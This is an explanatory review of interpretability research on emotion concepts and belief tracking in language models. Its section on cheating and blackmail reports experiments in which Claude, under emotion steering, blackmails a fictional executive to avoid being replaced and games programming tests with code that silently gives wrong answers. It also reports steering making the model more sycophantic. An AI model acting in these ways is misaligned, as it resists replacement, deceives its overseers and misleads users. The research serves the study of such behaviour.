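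Because Claude wrote the stories, the directions may partly reflect its writing habits. In the published sample, characters who are desperate, nervous or guilty all wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they contained the intended emotion. The directions also picked out the right emotions in ordinary documents, which would be hard to explain if they captured only Claude's clichés.

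The direction found for an emotion such as fear does depend partly on which examples of it the researchers used, though. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* derived directions for six emotions from seven collections of stories and pictures, using three models that can process both. By one measure, the relationships among the six emotions were more alike between different models given the same collection (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) than between different collections given to the same model (0.66).

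### Whether vocabulary alone could explain them

A story can avoid the word "desperate" and still contain many words that often appear near it, such as "begged", "arrested" and "rent". To measure how much can be inferred from this vocabulary, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced a language model's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the lists for all the words in a story discards their order, so "the dog frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the dog" have the same average.

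Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5 7B had written from the same instructions. On topics not used to make the directions, classifying stories by their averaged embeddings gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions made only from the embeddings of the emotion words gave the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time. In a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, accuracy hardly fell when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

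This weakens some of the evidence that seemed most intuitive. Claude's "desperate" direction responds to a message about lost savings and an eviction notice, but averaged word embeddings might too. The two studies used different stories, so comparing them can't show how much better Claude's activations would do than the averaged embeddings.

Barenholtz also reports a case in which language models clearly do better than averaged embeddings. Another team had found a direction for pain in 25 open models. Averaged embeddings could separate sentences about pain from mixed controls that included fear and other negative emotions, but they separated pain from intense pleasure poorly, scoring 0.66 to 0.71 where guessing scores 0.5. The language models separated the two in every case.

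Tests that change the meaning while barely changing the words are therefore more informative, and Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged embeddings can't address them. In one such test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active as the dose rose towards a life-threatening level.

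The version described earlier, in which the user feels great and asks for more, is harder still because the cheerful wording suggests that nothing is wrong. The early layers showed no consistent difference between the safe dose and the dangerous one. In later layers, the two doses differed along the "terrified" direction, and the difference was largest just before Claude's reply. To produce this result, the model has to combine the dose with the drug's name and some knowledge of safe doses, and discount the user's stated mood.

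Negation provides another test, since "I am not happy" contains the word "happy". Whether a user claimed to feel an emotion or not to feel it, the matching direction was active at the emotion word in the early layers. By the late layers, its activation had fallen almost to zero for the negated claim but stayed high for the positive one.

The researchers also wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, for instance as "her", that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. An average over the words would contain both emotions without showing who felt which.

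These templates are few and simple. A model could also have learned to associate large doses of Tylenol with frightened writing without having a general concept of fear. But that explanation would need a separate association for each test, whereas a single direction that represents fear accounts for the dose results, the negations and the responses to ordinary documents.

### Whose emotion the directions track

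Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever it belongs to. An active "desperate" direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is in a desperate state.

The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone. In one, a user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's advice. Readings of the emotion directions at the last token before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. So by the time Claude starts to write, the directions mostly reflect the tone of what it is about to say.

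Context does carry over to some extent. In another pair of messages, one user says their marriage has been going well and the other says it has been going badly, and both then describe the same anniversary party in the same words. The model's late layers still represented the two cases differently during the description.

Claude also has separate directions for the emotions of the person speaking and of the person they are speaking to. The two sets are almost at right angles. Neither is specific to the assistant, since the researchers found the same arrangement in conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2". Steering towards fear in the current speaker made Claude answer a simple greeting by saying that it didn't know what to do and needed help, while steering towards fear in the other speaker made it tell the user that they were safe.

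Another set of directions responds when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. The "anger" version became active when users insulted Claude and it answered calmly. Steering suggests that these directions represent the act of covering up an emotion, rather than a hidden emotion. In a story where David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him, steering towards the "fear" version made David insist that he wasn't afraid of anything. These directions also had little or no effect on how often Claude resorted to blackmail in the test described below.

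None of this amounts to a lasting mood. The researchers trained a 15-way probe to find one, but it failed on ordinary documents. Claude may instead retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when it needs it. That would make its emotion concepts unlike the emotions of a person, who stays sad after terrible news even while reading a cheerful sentence.

Critics have objected to the phrase "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations only modulate its output. It adds that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so the neat, separate directions that represent emotions in Claude make it less like a person. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) holds that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete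 artificial emotions. Even if both objections are right, an emotion concept learned from text could still change what a model does.

### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether emotion concepts change Claude's choices. They wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. They then asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, with each pair presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions.

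From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores come from chess, where they rank players by whom they beat. On the usual scale, an activity that scores d points more than another should win this share of their contests:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Being trusted scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and defrauding the elderly scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (r = −0.74). There were exceptions to the "blissful" pattern. Claude's highest-scoring activity, admitting when it is uncertain or might be wrong, hardly activated that direction, while working on something boring activated it quite strongly and scored only 1,159.

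To test whether the directions affect the choices or only correlate with them, the researchers steered the model by adding an emotion direction while Claude read the descriptions of half of the activities. They left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the formula above, an activity that had won half of its contests against a rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference in the unsteered model also tended to have larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

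The steering may have changed some of Claude's choices by making it misread the activities, rather than by making the same activities more appealing. The added direction was half as long as a typical activation in those layers, which is a large change. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the activities under the same steering, it sometimes lost track of what they were. With moderate "blissful" steering, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and instead talked about brightening someone's day.

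The result also provides little evidence about specific emotions. The correlation between an emotion's direction and preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76), so a model that tracked only good and bad could produce much the same pattern.

The directions correlated with Claude's preferences about equally in every layer, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. This illustrates how a direction can be readable without the model using it.

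### Cheating and blackmail

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering, at most a tenth of the length of a typical activation. The rise in cheating mentioned earlier, from about 5% to about 70%, occurred on seven impossible programming tasks as the strength of the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Increasing the strength of the "calm" direction reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

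In one of these tasks, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The lists in the tests were evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8, and such lists can be summed with a quick formula. In an honest run, Claude reported that the time limit was probably too strict. In a run steered towards desperation, it wrote a function that checked ten of the numbers and, if they were evenly spaced, applied the formula to the whole list. This function would pass the tests but return a wrong total, without warning, if a number after those ten broke the pattern.

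In the blackmail test, Claude played Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released one too readily recognised the test and never resorted to blackmail. The table gives the results for this scenario and for the list task, all with steering at 0.05.

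| Behaviour | Direction | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the list task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the list task | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the blackmail results, unlike the preference results, can't be explained by good and bad feelings alone. They also show that steering at this strength doesn't always make Claude misbehave.

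Other emotions changed the kind of misbehaviour as well as the amount. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it rarer, because Claude then tended to expose the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. With less nervousness, it blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. These effects are plausible, but the researchers worked out most of the explanations after reading the transcripts, and people can find a reason why an emotion would lead to almost anything. If happiness had increased blackmail, someone could have attributed it to recklessness. The predictions that desperation would increase misconduct and calm would reduce it are better supported, because the researchers had looked for these patterns in unsteered runs before they steered.

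Desperation didn't always show in what Claude wrote. When the model was steered towards desperation, its reasoning became frantic in the blackmail scenario but read as calm and methodical in the list task. Steering it away from calm in the list task produced about as much cheating but left more traces in the text, such as outbursts in capital letters and an explicit question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone who read only the text would have caught those runs more easily.

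In the list task, the direction seems to have changed Claude's choice of solution without desperate words appearing, as the character-modelling view would predict. This matters for the dispute with the surface-statistics view because, if the direction worked only by making desperate words more likely, and those words then led to desperate acts, one would expect to see the words. The evidence comes from individual transcripts, though, and the researchers don't say how often this happens.

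Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also generally made Claude more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested politely that they were noticing coincidences and forgetting the misses. It told them not to fear their gift when steered towards "loving", and rejected the idea more bluntly when steered away from it.

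### Emotional tone in smaller models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional language. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 480 short descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply to each one in six ways, expressing anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they averaged the model's activations across the six replies and subtracted that average from each, which cancelled out the subject matter and left a direction for each emotion. When they added these directions to the model's activations without telling it which emotion to express, it replied in the intended tone 91% of the time.

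Wang and colleagues then identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each direction. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and an attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. Switching off just two to four of the identified neurons per layer sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the model's activations, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Different emotions used mostly different neurons but shared many attention heads. When the researchers stimulated the selected neurons and heads together, the model's replies had the intended tone 99.65% of the time. They used another language model to assess the tone and checked its assessments by hand.

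The switching-off result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose neurons that strongly push activations along the emotion direction, then measured the effect of switching them off along that same direction. The stimulation result doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the text the model produces. But it only shows a change in tone, and the model's emotion directions came from explicit instructions to sound angry or sad. It doesn't show that anger changes the model's decisions, which is what the blackmail test was meant to detect.

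The same directions worked less well in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. When told to express these emotions, the model succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes it resist negative emotions. If so, a failed steering experiment doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because later training may have weakened the link between the concept and what the model writes.

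Evidence from several languages would help show that emotion directions don't depend on English phrasing. Sofroniew and colleagues mention two related studies. Reichman and colleagues found structured representations of emotion and used them to change how models perceive emotion. Wu and colleagues found internal features that predict people's emotional ratings of words across languages. As Sofroniew and colleagues describe them, neither result concerns decisions like those Claude made in the blackmail test.

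### Ordinary use or only possible influence

Steering can trigger processes that ordinary text never would, so the evidence from unsteered runs is at least as important as the steering evidence for the claim that Claude uses the concept of desperation without being asked to.

In those runs, the "desperate" direction became active at times when a person might feel desperate, although no prompt asked about desperation. In a real programming session, it rose when Claude noted how much of its token budget it had used with work still to do. In the list task, it rose with each failed attempt and fell once the cheating solution had passed. In a blackmail run, it was low while Claude read routine company news and high when Claude reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided to threaten Kyle.

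Activation along the desperation direction also rose when Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, so the direction isn't specific to Alex. The researchers steered throughout the test, so they may have made Kyle seem more desperate as well as Alex, and a more desperate Kyle would be a more tempting target. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from Claude acting as a desperate character would.

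Sofroniew and colleagues also compared six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 50 runs of each. The versions that led to more blackmail activated "desperate" more and "calm" less, even before Claude had written anything. We would expect this pattern if these concepts ordinarily affected what Claude does, but six versions are very few. A more threatening scenario would also probably increase both the activation of "desperate" and the rate of blackmail, even if neither affected the other.

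The size of the push also matters, since the steering effects that Shih and colleagues measured almost vanished when the push was the size that occurs naturally. The blackmail experiments used a push of about 5% of a typical activation. Whether that is large depends on how much the "desperate" direction varies between a calm run and a desperate one, but the study reports that variation in different units from its steering strengths, so the two are hard to compare.

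The fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% when researchers subtracted desperation is better evidence that Claude ordinarily uses the concept than the rise to 72% when they added it. The fall shows that Claude's unsteered behaviour depends on something that the subtraction can disrupt. But subtracting a fixed amount may also push the model past neutral towards the opposite of desperation. Words that the desperation direction makes less likely include "pleased" and "enjoying", so Claude might refrain from blackmail because the researchers had in effect added contentment.

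Removing a direction avoids this, since it only sets the reading to zero. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* removed the directions for six emotions at once in models looking at photographs of faces. This made the models considerably worse at recognising the emotions, and did much more harm than removing the same number of random directions. This is good evidence that those models ordinarily use the directions to recognise emotions, but the task asked about emotions, so it doesn't show that the models use the directions when they aren't asked about them.

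The corresponding test for Claude would remove the "desperate" direction from ordinary runs of the blackmail scenario. If the blackmail rate fell clearly below 22%, and removing other directions caused no drop, that would show that desperation normally contributes to the decision. If the rate stayed the same, the direction might affect the decision only when researchers manipulate it, or other parts of the network might have compensated for its removal. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that many representations contribute to behaviour like this, some human-like and some not, so even after a clear drop, the "desperate" direction would probably explain only part of the behaviour.

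## Whether belief reasoning uses mechanisms specific to minds

The emotion experiments showed that a concept can change a model's behavior, but they did not show how the model works out which emotion is relevant. Researchers have traced belief reasoning further, from the words of a story through individual model components to the answer, so they can ask whether any part of the computation is specific to minds.

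### The false-belief task and its altered versions

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Psychologists ask a child where Sally will look for the marble (in the basket). They also ask where it is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. In another version, a container has unexpected contents, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and psychologists ask what someone who has only read the label believes is inside.

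Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 stories of both kinds. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability of being the next word after "John thinks that the cat is in the". But Shapira and colleagues point out that all of Kosinski's stories involved false beliefs, so a model could have got every one right by always naming the place where the object wasn't.

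Ullman also made GPT-3.5 fail with alterations other than the transparent bag. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam couldn't read the label, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore it, and 87% when she had filled and labelled the bag herself. In the cat story, it gave "basket" 99% even for Mark, who had moved the cat, though that prompt is a little confusing because it adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" after "She loves eating", although an earlier version of the prompt with an accidental extra space had produced "chocolate".

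Shapira and colleagues turned these alterations into a larger test. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% on both alterations that let the character see the object, one with transparent containers and one with the object on the containers instead of in them. An older model had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these, respectively. GPT-4 may have done worse because it had learned the standard plot too well. But the older model may have scored higher just because its answers were less consistent, since choosing between the two places at random would score 50%.

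In the experiment by Sclar and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 9% on stories that varied who entered, left, moved things and told others what had happened. These were the worst cases the researchers could find, so the score doesn't reflect typical performance.

Newer models have done better on some stories that require working out what a character noticed. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains stories in which characters miss events, misread them or hear false reports. In September 2026, without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of the questions about a single character's belief, compared with 72.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, 69.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These stories aren't versions of Ullman's, so the scores don't show how the same models would do on his transparent-bag story.

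Question format also affects scores. On the 900 questions about the prose versions of the stories, including harder ones about nested beliefs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34% when it had to write its own answer and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but GPT-6 Sol gained only about three points from them, so Claude's low score without options probably understates how well it can track beliefs.

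### How 41 open models compare with people

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with public weights from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In the matching story, David is there when she moves it. Every story mentioned each place twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and last, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first or the most recent one.

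They measured how strongly a model preferred the original place to the new one:

log odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

A model that tracks what David knows should have higher log odds when he is absent. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) showed a reliable difference, all in the right direction. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, was right 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, 613 people were right 82.7% of the time.

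Larger models generally did better, with each tenfold increase in size adding about eight percentage points. The best model trailed people by about eight points. Size alone doesn't seem to close that gap, because the models with around 70 billion parameters scored no higher than 73.4%. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics, as these models capture them, explain some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. Stronger models might explain more.

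The word "thinks" had a separate effect. Both people and models chose the original place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", whether or not David had seen the move. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. A likely reason for the effect is that speakers often say "he thinks" when they doubt he is right, and a model can learn this pattern from text without working out what anyone has seen. The pattern would also have made Kosinski's stories easier, because many of his questions used "thinks" or "believes" and the character was always wrong.

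### How a model looks up what a character believes

A score of 74.5% doesn't show how a model gets the right answers. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process in Llama 3 70B Instruct using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what Bob believes is in the bottle.

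The model relies on what the researchers call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays with the coat, the owner carries the other half, and the attendant matches the two. The model does this twice:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
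2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of Bob's label and the bottle's label, together with the label "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. It matches them with the pair stored at "beer" and brings back the label "first drink".
4. It then uses "first drink" to find "beer" again, and this time brings back the word itself.

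Attention heads do the matching. A head computes a list of numbers q from the last token and a list k from each earlier token, and attends to an earlier token in proportion to:

exp(q · k / √d)

Here d is the length of each list. When the labels encoded in q and k match, the product q · k is large, so the head takes most of its information from that token. This arrangement is useful because the question comes after the story. The model can store the labels while processing the story and use them to work out the answer later.

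Prakash and colleagues tested this account by patching activations from one story into another. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the model would normally answer "coffee". In the other story, the answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers replaced the activations at the original story's last token with those from the other story. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the patch had carried over the position of the drink to retrieve, not the word itself. From layer 56 onwards, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

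When a story also includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses a third lookback. It labels that sentence, and later tokens use the label to retrieve information about the person Bob observed. This information is probably Carla's order label, which would let the model treat what she did as something Bob knows, but the researchers couldn't confirm this.

The instructions in these experiments made the task easier by stating that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The model therefore didn't need to have learned beforehand that people form beliefs from what they see. In the stories where neither character could see the other, it also had to identify a lack of belief rather than a false belief.

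The researchers found the same process in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. They also found preliminary signs of it in BigToM, a set of more natural stories that do involve false beliefs, but there the model stored some of the labels in different directions of its activations. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could reliably handle statements about who could see whom.

Nothing in the first two lookbacks depends on minds. The same steps would work for a question about what Bob put in the bottle. The third comes closer to depending on minds because it deals with observation, but a model might use a similar process to answer questions about an office that receives copies of another office's files. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare belief stories with tasks that have the same structure but don't involve minds.

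### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues made that comparison with three matched tasks. In a belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. In other versions, Alice watches Bob move the truck, or the photographer takes the picture afterwards, so the belief or photograph is up to date.

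In the third task, a Python program creates a list called a, then runs either "b = a.copy()" or "b = a". The first command makes b a separate copy, which keeps its old contents when a changes. The second makes both names refer to the same list, so b changes too. After the program changes an item in a, the model has to say what the corresponding item in b is.

The researchers wanted to distinguish attention heads that carry the answer from heads that carry the fact that a record is out of date. Suppose the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away in one story, and from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches in another. She would go to Elm Avenue in both. Copying a head from the first story into the second should change nothing if the head carries only the answer, but should make the model say Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be, if the head carries "out of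 date". To find heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs of stories with different answers in which both beliefs were true or both were false.

They tested each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct this way. The heads that detected when a record differed from the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Few heads were in both sets. When both the answer and the truth of the belief changed, the sum of a head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect (r = 0.98).

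The heads that detected divergence in belief stories also did so in the other tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, effects in belief stories correlated at 0.87 with effects in code and 0.76 with effects in photograph stories. The match isn't perfect, so some heads may matter more for beliefs. In the belief stories, 49 heads had a detectable effect, compared with only 19 in the photograph stories, but the belief test could detect smaller effects, so this difference doesn't establish that there are extra heads for beliefs.

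The profiles could correlate even if the heads carried different signals in each task. To test this, the researchers took 22 of the divergence heads and calculated the average difference in their output between up-to-date and out-of-date records for each task. They then added these differences, called directions here, while the model answered questions from each task, scaling them to the size that naturally occurs in that task. On belief questions, directions from photographs shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits relative to random directions of the same size, compared with 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions.

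| Questions about | Directions from beliefs | Directions from photographs | Directions from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the tasks share a signal, since memorised stories about Sally and Anne would not explain why a direction derived from Python code changes the model's answer about where Alice goes. However, directions from code had only a weak effect on photograph questions, so the signal isn't identical across tasks.

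In all the stories, the outdated answer was also the first place mentioned, so a head that carried "choose the first place" would look just like one that carried "out of date". In code, the researchers could vary these separately, and the activity of the divergence heads followed whether the list was a copy much more closely than it followed the item's position. When they put the answer in the same position in both programs, copying the heads' activity still changed the model's preference by about as much as before.

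Another experiment used copied lists that still matched the original at the item in question. The divergence heads responded more to whether the model was dealing with a separate copy than to whether the item differed, although in this experiment their activity also followed its position. If the same is true in stories, the signal may mark a record as separate rather than wrong. That would be closer to the concept of belief, because Alice has her own view of where the truck is even if nobody has moved it.

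Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal directs the retrieval heads to either the old value or the current one, which a lookback then fetches. When they subtracted the signal for a false belief, the retrieval heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the answer changed in only about 5% of those stories. When they added the signal to stories with true beliefs, the answer switched to the old location 31% of the time. The signal therefore influences retrieval, but the model must also use other information.

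Gemma-2-27B-it had a similar arrangement for beliefs and photographs, but the steering results and the evidence that the heads affect answers about code come only from Qwen. The experiments used just three kinds of story and one kind of program, so they don't show that the same heads handle longer stories in which a character's belief changes several times.

### Whether shared machinery leaves room for a concept of belief

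One could argue that these models have no concept of belief. Alice's belief can make her drive to the wrong street, and a phone call can correct it, but neither is true of a photograph. If a model answers questions about Alice using the same signal it uses for a copied list, its answer may not depend on anything that distinguishes a believer from a list. Passing the false-belief task would then show only that the model can keep track of old and new values.

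This conclusion assumes that the shared signal is the whole computation, but the model must first work out whether the record is out of date. For Alice, that depends on whether she saw Bob move the truck; for a photograph, on when it was taken; and for a list, on whether the program copied it. In the experiments that found the shared heads, researchers changed the heads' output at the last token, when the model had already read the story and could have worked this out. The experiments could therefore have missed belief-specific knowledge that the model used earlier.

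Ullman's alterations mostly test this earlier step. A model needs knowledge of how people acquire beliefs to infer that a transparent bag, a friend's warning or an inability to read changes what Sam believes. GPT-3.5's failures suggest that it often lacked this knowledge or didn't use it. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the stories in which someone tells the character about the move, which suggests that it could sometimes use knowledge of how being told something changes beliefs. But these stories mention the new location again, which may also have made GPT-4 more likely to give it as the answer.

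A concept doesn't need its own mechanism. An accountant can have a concept of debt while using the same arithmetic for debts and apples. A model could likewise build a concept of belief from general-purpose mechanisms, provided it also connected beliefs with seeing, hearing, being told and acting.

That is a reasonable account of what a concept could be, but it isn't evidence that these models have one. Without further tests, its defenders could describe almost any mechanism as one of the general parts. The Qwen results show that a shared mechanism helps produce the answer, but not whether the model treats beliefs and photographs differently where it should.

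A better test would include the same news in a story about a belief and a story about a photograph. In one story, Mark tells Alice where the truck has gone. In the other, he tells the owner of the photograph. The news should change where Alice expects to find the truck, but not what the photograph shows. If a model answered both correctly, researchers could patch the model's activations at the sentence in which Mark gives the news to find where it begins to process the two stories differently. Components that mattered only in Alice's story would be better candidates for belief-specific mechanisms than anything found at the last token.

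### Questions about beliefs about beliefs

A question with more layers of belief doesn't necessarily require more understanding of minds. For example, a question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched when someone last moved the cake, and saw each other watching, the answer is where that person put it, so a model can answer from that event alone.

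You and colleagues call the number of different events that settle the layers the effective order of a question. They take the first layer alone (where does Amy think the cake is?), then the first two, and so on, and find the latest event that settles each one. If s₁ to s_k are the events for a question with k layers, the effective order is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|

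When everyone sees the same last move, r is 1. When each layer depends on a different event, r equals k.

Most of the hardest questions in three existing tests required following fewer layers of belief than their wording suggested. Only 36.2% of those in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM had a different event for every layer. For 85% of the four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, the answer either matched the answer to a simpler question about the story or was the object's real location. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can follow four layers of belief.

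GPT-4o and Llama did badly on ExploreToM, the test by Sclar and colleagues. But in its published sample, nearly all of the two-layer location questions depend on a single event. Stories can therefore be very hard for a model even when the question has a low effective order.

You et al. wrote new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% with one layer to 32.5% with four, and the average for the four models fell from 73.5% to 20%. With extended reasoning, the models averaged 60.5% with four layers. Twenty people averaged 58.3% with one layer and 6.7% with four, but they couldn't reread the stories, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. On four-layer questions that allowed shortcuts, people scored 41.7%.

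Shortcuts produced right answers in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On questions with at least two layers, they scored 64% and 56% when a shortcut gave the right answer, and only 10% each when it didn't. Many of their wrong answers to four-layer questions were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. The researchers blocked the models' attention to one paragraph of a story at a time. When a model had answered a shorter question by mistake, its answer usually depended most on the paragraph that determined the answer to that question.

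Correct answers depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the full question, and hiding the paragraphs that settled shorter versions of it had little effect. The models may therefore find the decisive event without working out each person's belief in turn, though the researchers say intermediate representations could still exist. The researchers didn't compare these questions with similar ones about copies of copies or photographs of photographs, so it's unclear from the results whether this search is specific to minds.

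One experiment separated the work of establishing who knows what from the search for an answer. A model first recorded who had noticed each event and who knew that those people had noticed it. An ordinary computer program then searched the records for the answer. On 90 test questions, this method was right 73.1% of the time with records written by models, and every time with correct records. The program needed no knowledge of people to do the search, and all of the errors came from the records.

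## Whether the concepts come from pretraining

Most of the models in the experiments on emotions and beliefs had already been through post-training, so those experiments can't show when the models learned about minds. Showing that a model has an ability before post-training is fairly easy. Showing that an assistant's behaviour depends on what the model learned in pretraining is harder, and there is less evidence for it. Finding out which texts the model learned from is hardest, and there is the least evidence on that question.

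### False beliefs at different points in training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses them to find when models begin to pass false-belief tasks. It uses the same stories as Trott and colleagues, including the one in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge.

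Of the two open model families tested, Pythia and OLMo 2, only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and they did so late in pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it had plenty of text. The ability therefore seems to need both a large model and a lot of text. But the two families also differ in what their training text contains, which could explain part of the gap.

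Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used the same stories in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* and found that OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to handle false beliefs. It scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5% to beat chance on false beliefs. (They call this 25 times as long, but the percentages imply 250 times.) They also searched OLMo 2's training data for the test stories and found none, so the model can't have memorised them, although it may have learned from similar ones.

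The table shows how often OLMo 2 chose the right place at the end of pretraining. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Story and final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David is out; "David goes to get the wine from the" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| David is out; "David thinks the wine is in the" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| David is there; "David goes to get the wine from the" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
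| David is there; "David thinks the wine is in the" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

A model that always chose the original place after "thinks" would score 100% when David is out and 0% when he is there. The 13B model came close, scoring 94% and 19%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, like Trott and colleagues, attribute this pattern to the association of "thinks" with mistaken beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered the post-trained 7B model using the difference between its activations for sentences with "thinks" and sentences with "goes to get". When they added this difference to the model's activations for sentences without "thinks", it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The checkpoints show that the same bias formed during pretraining.

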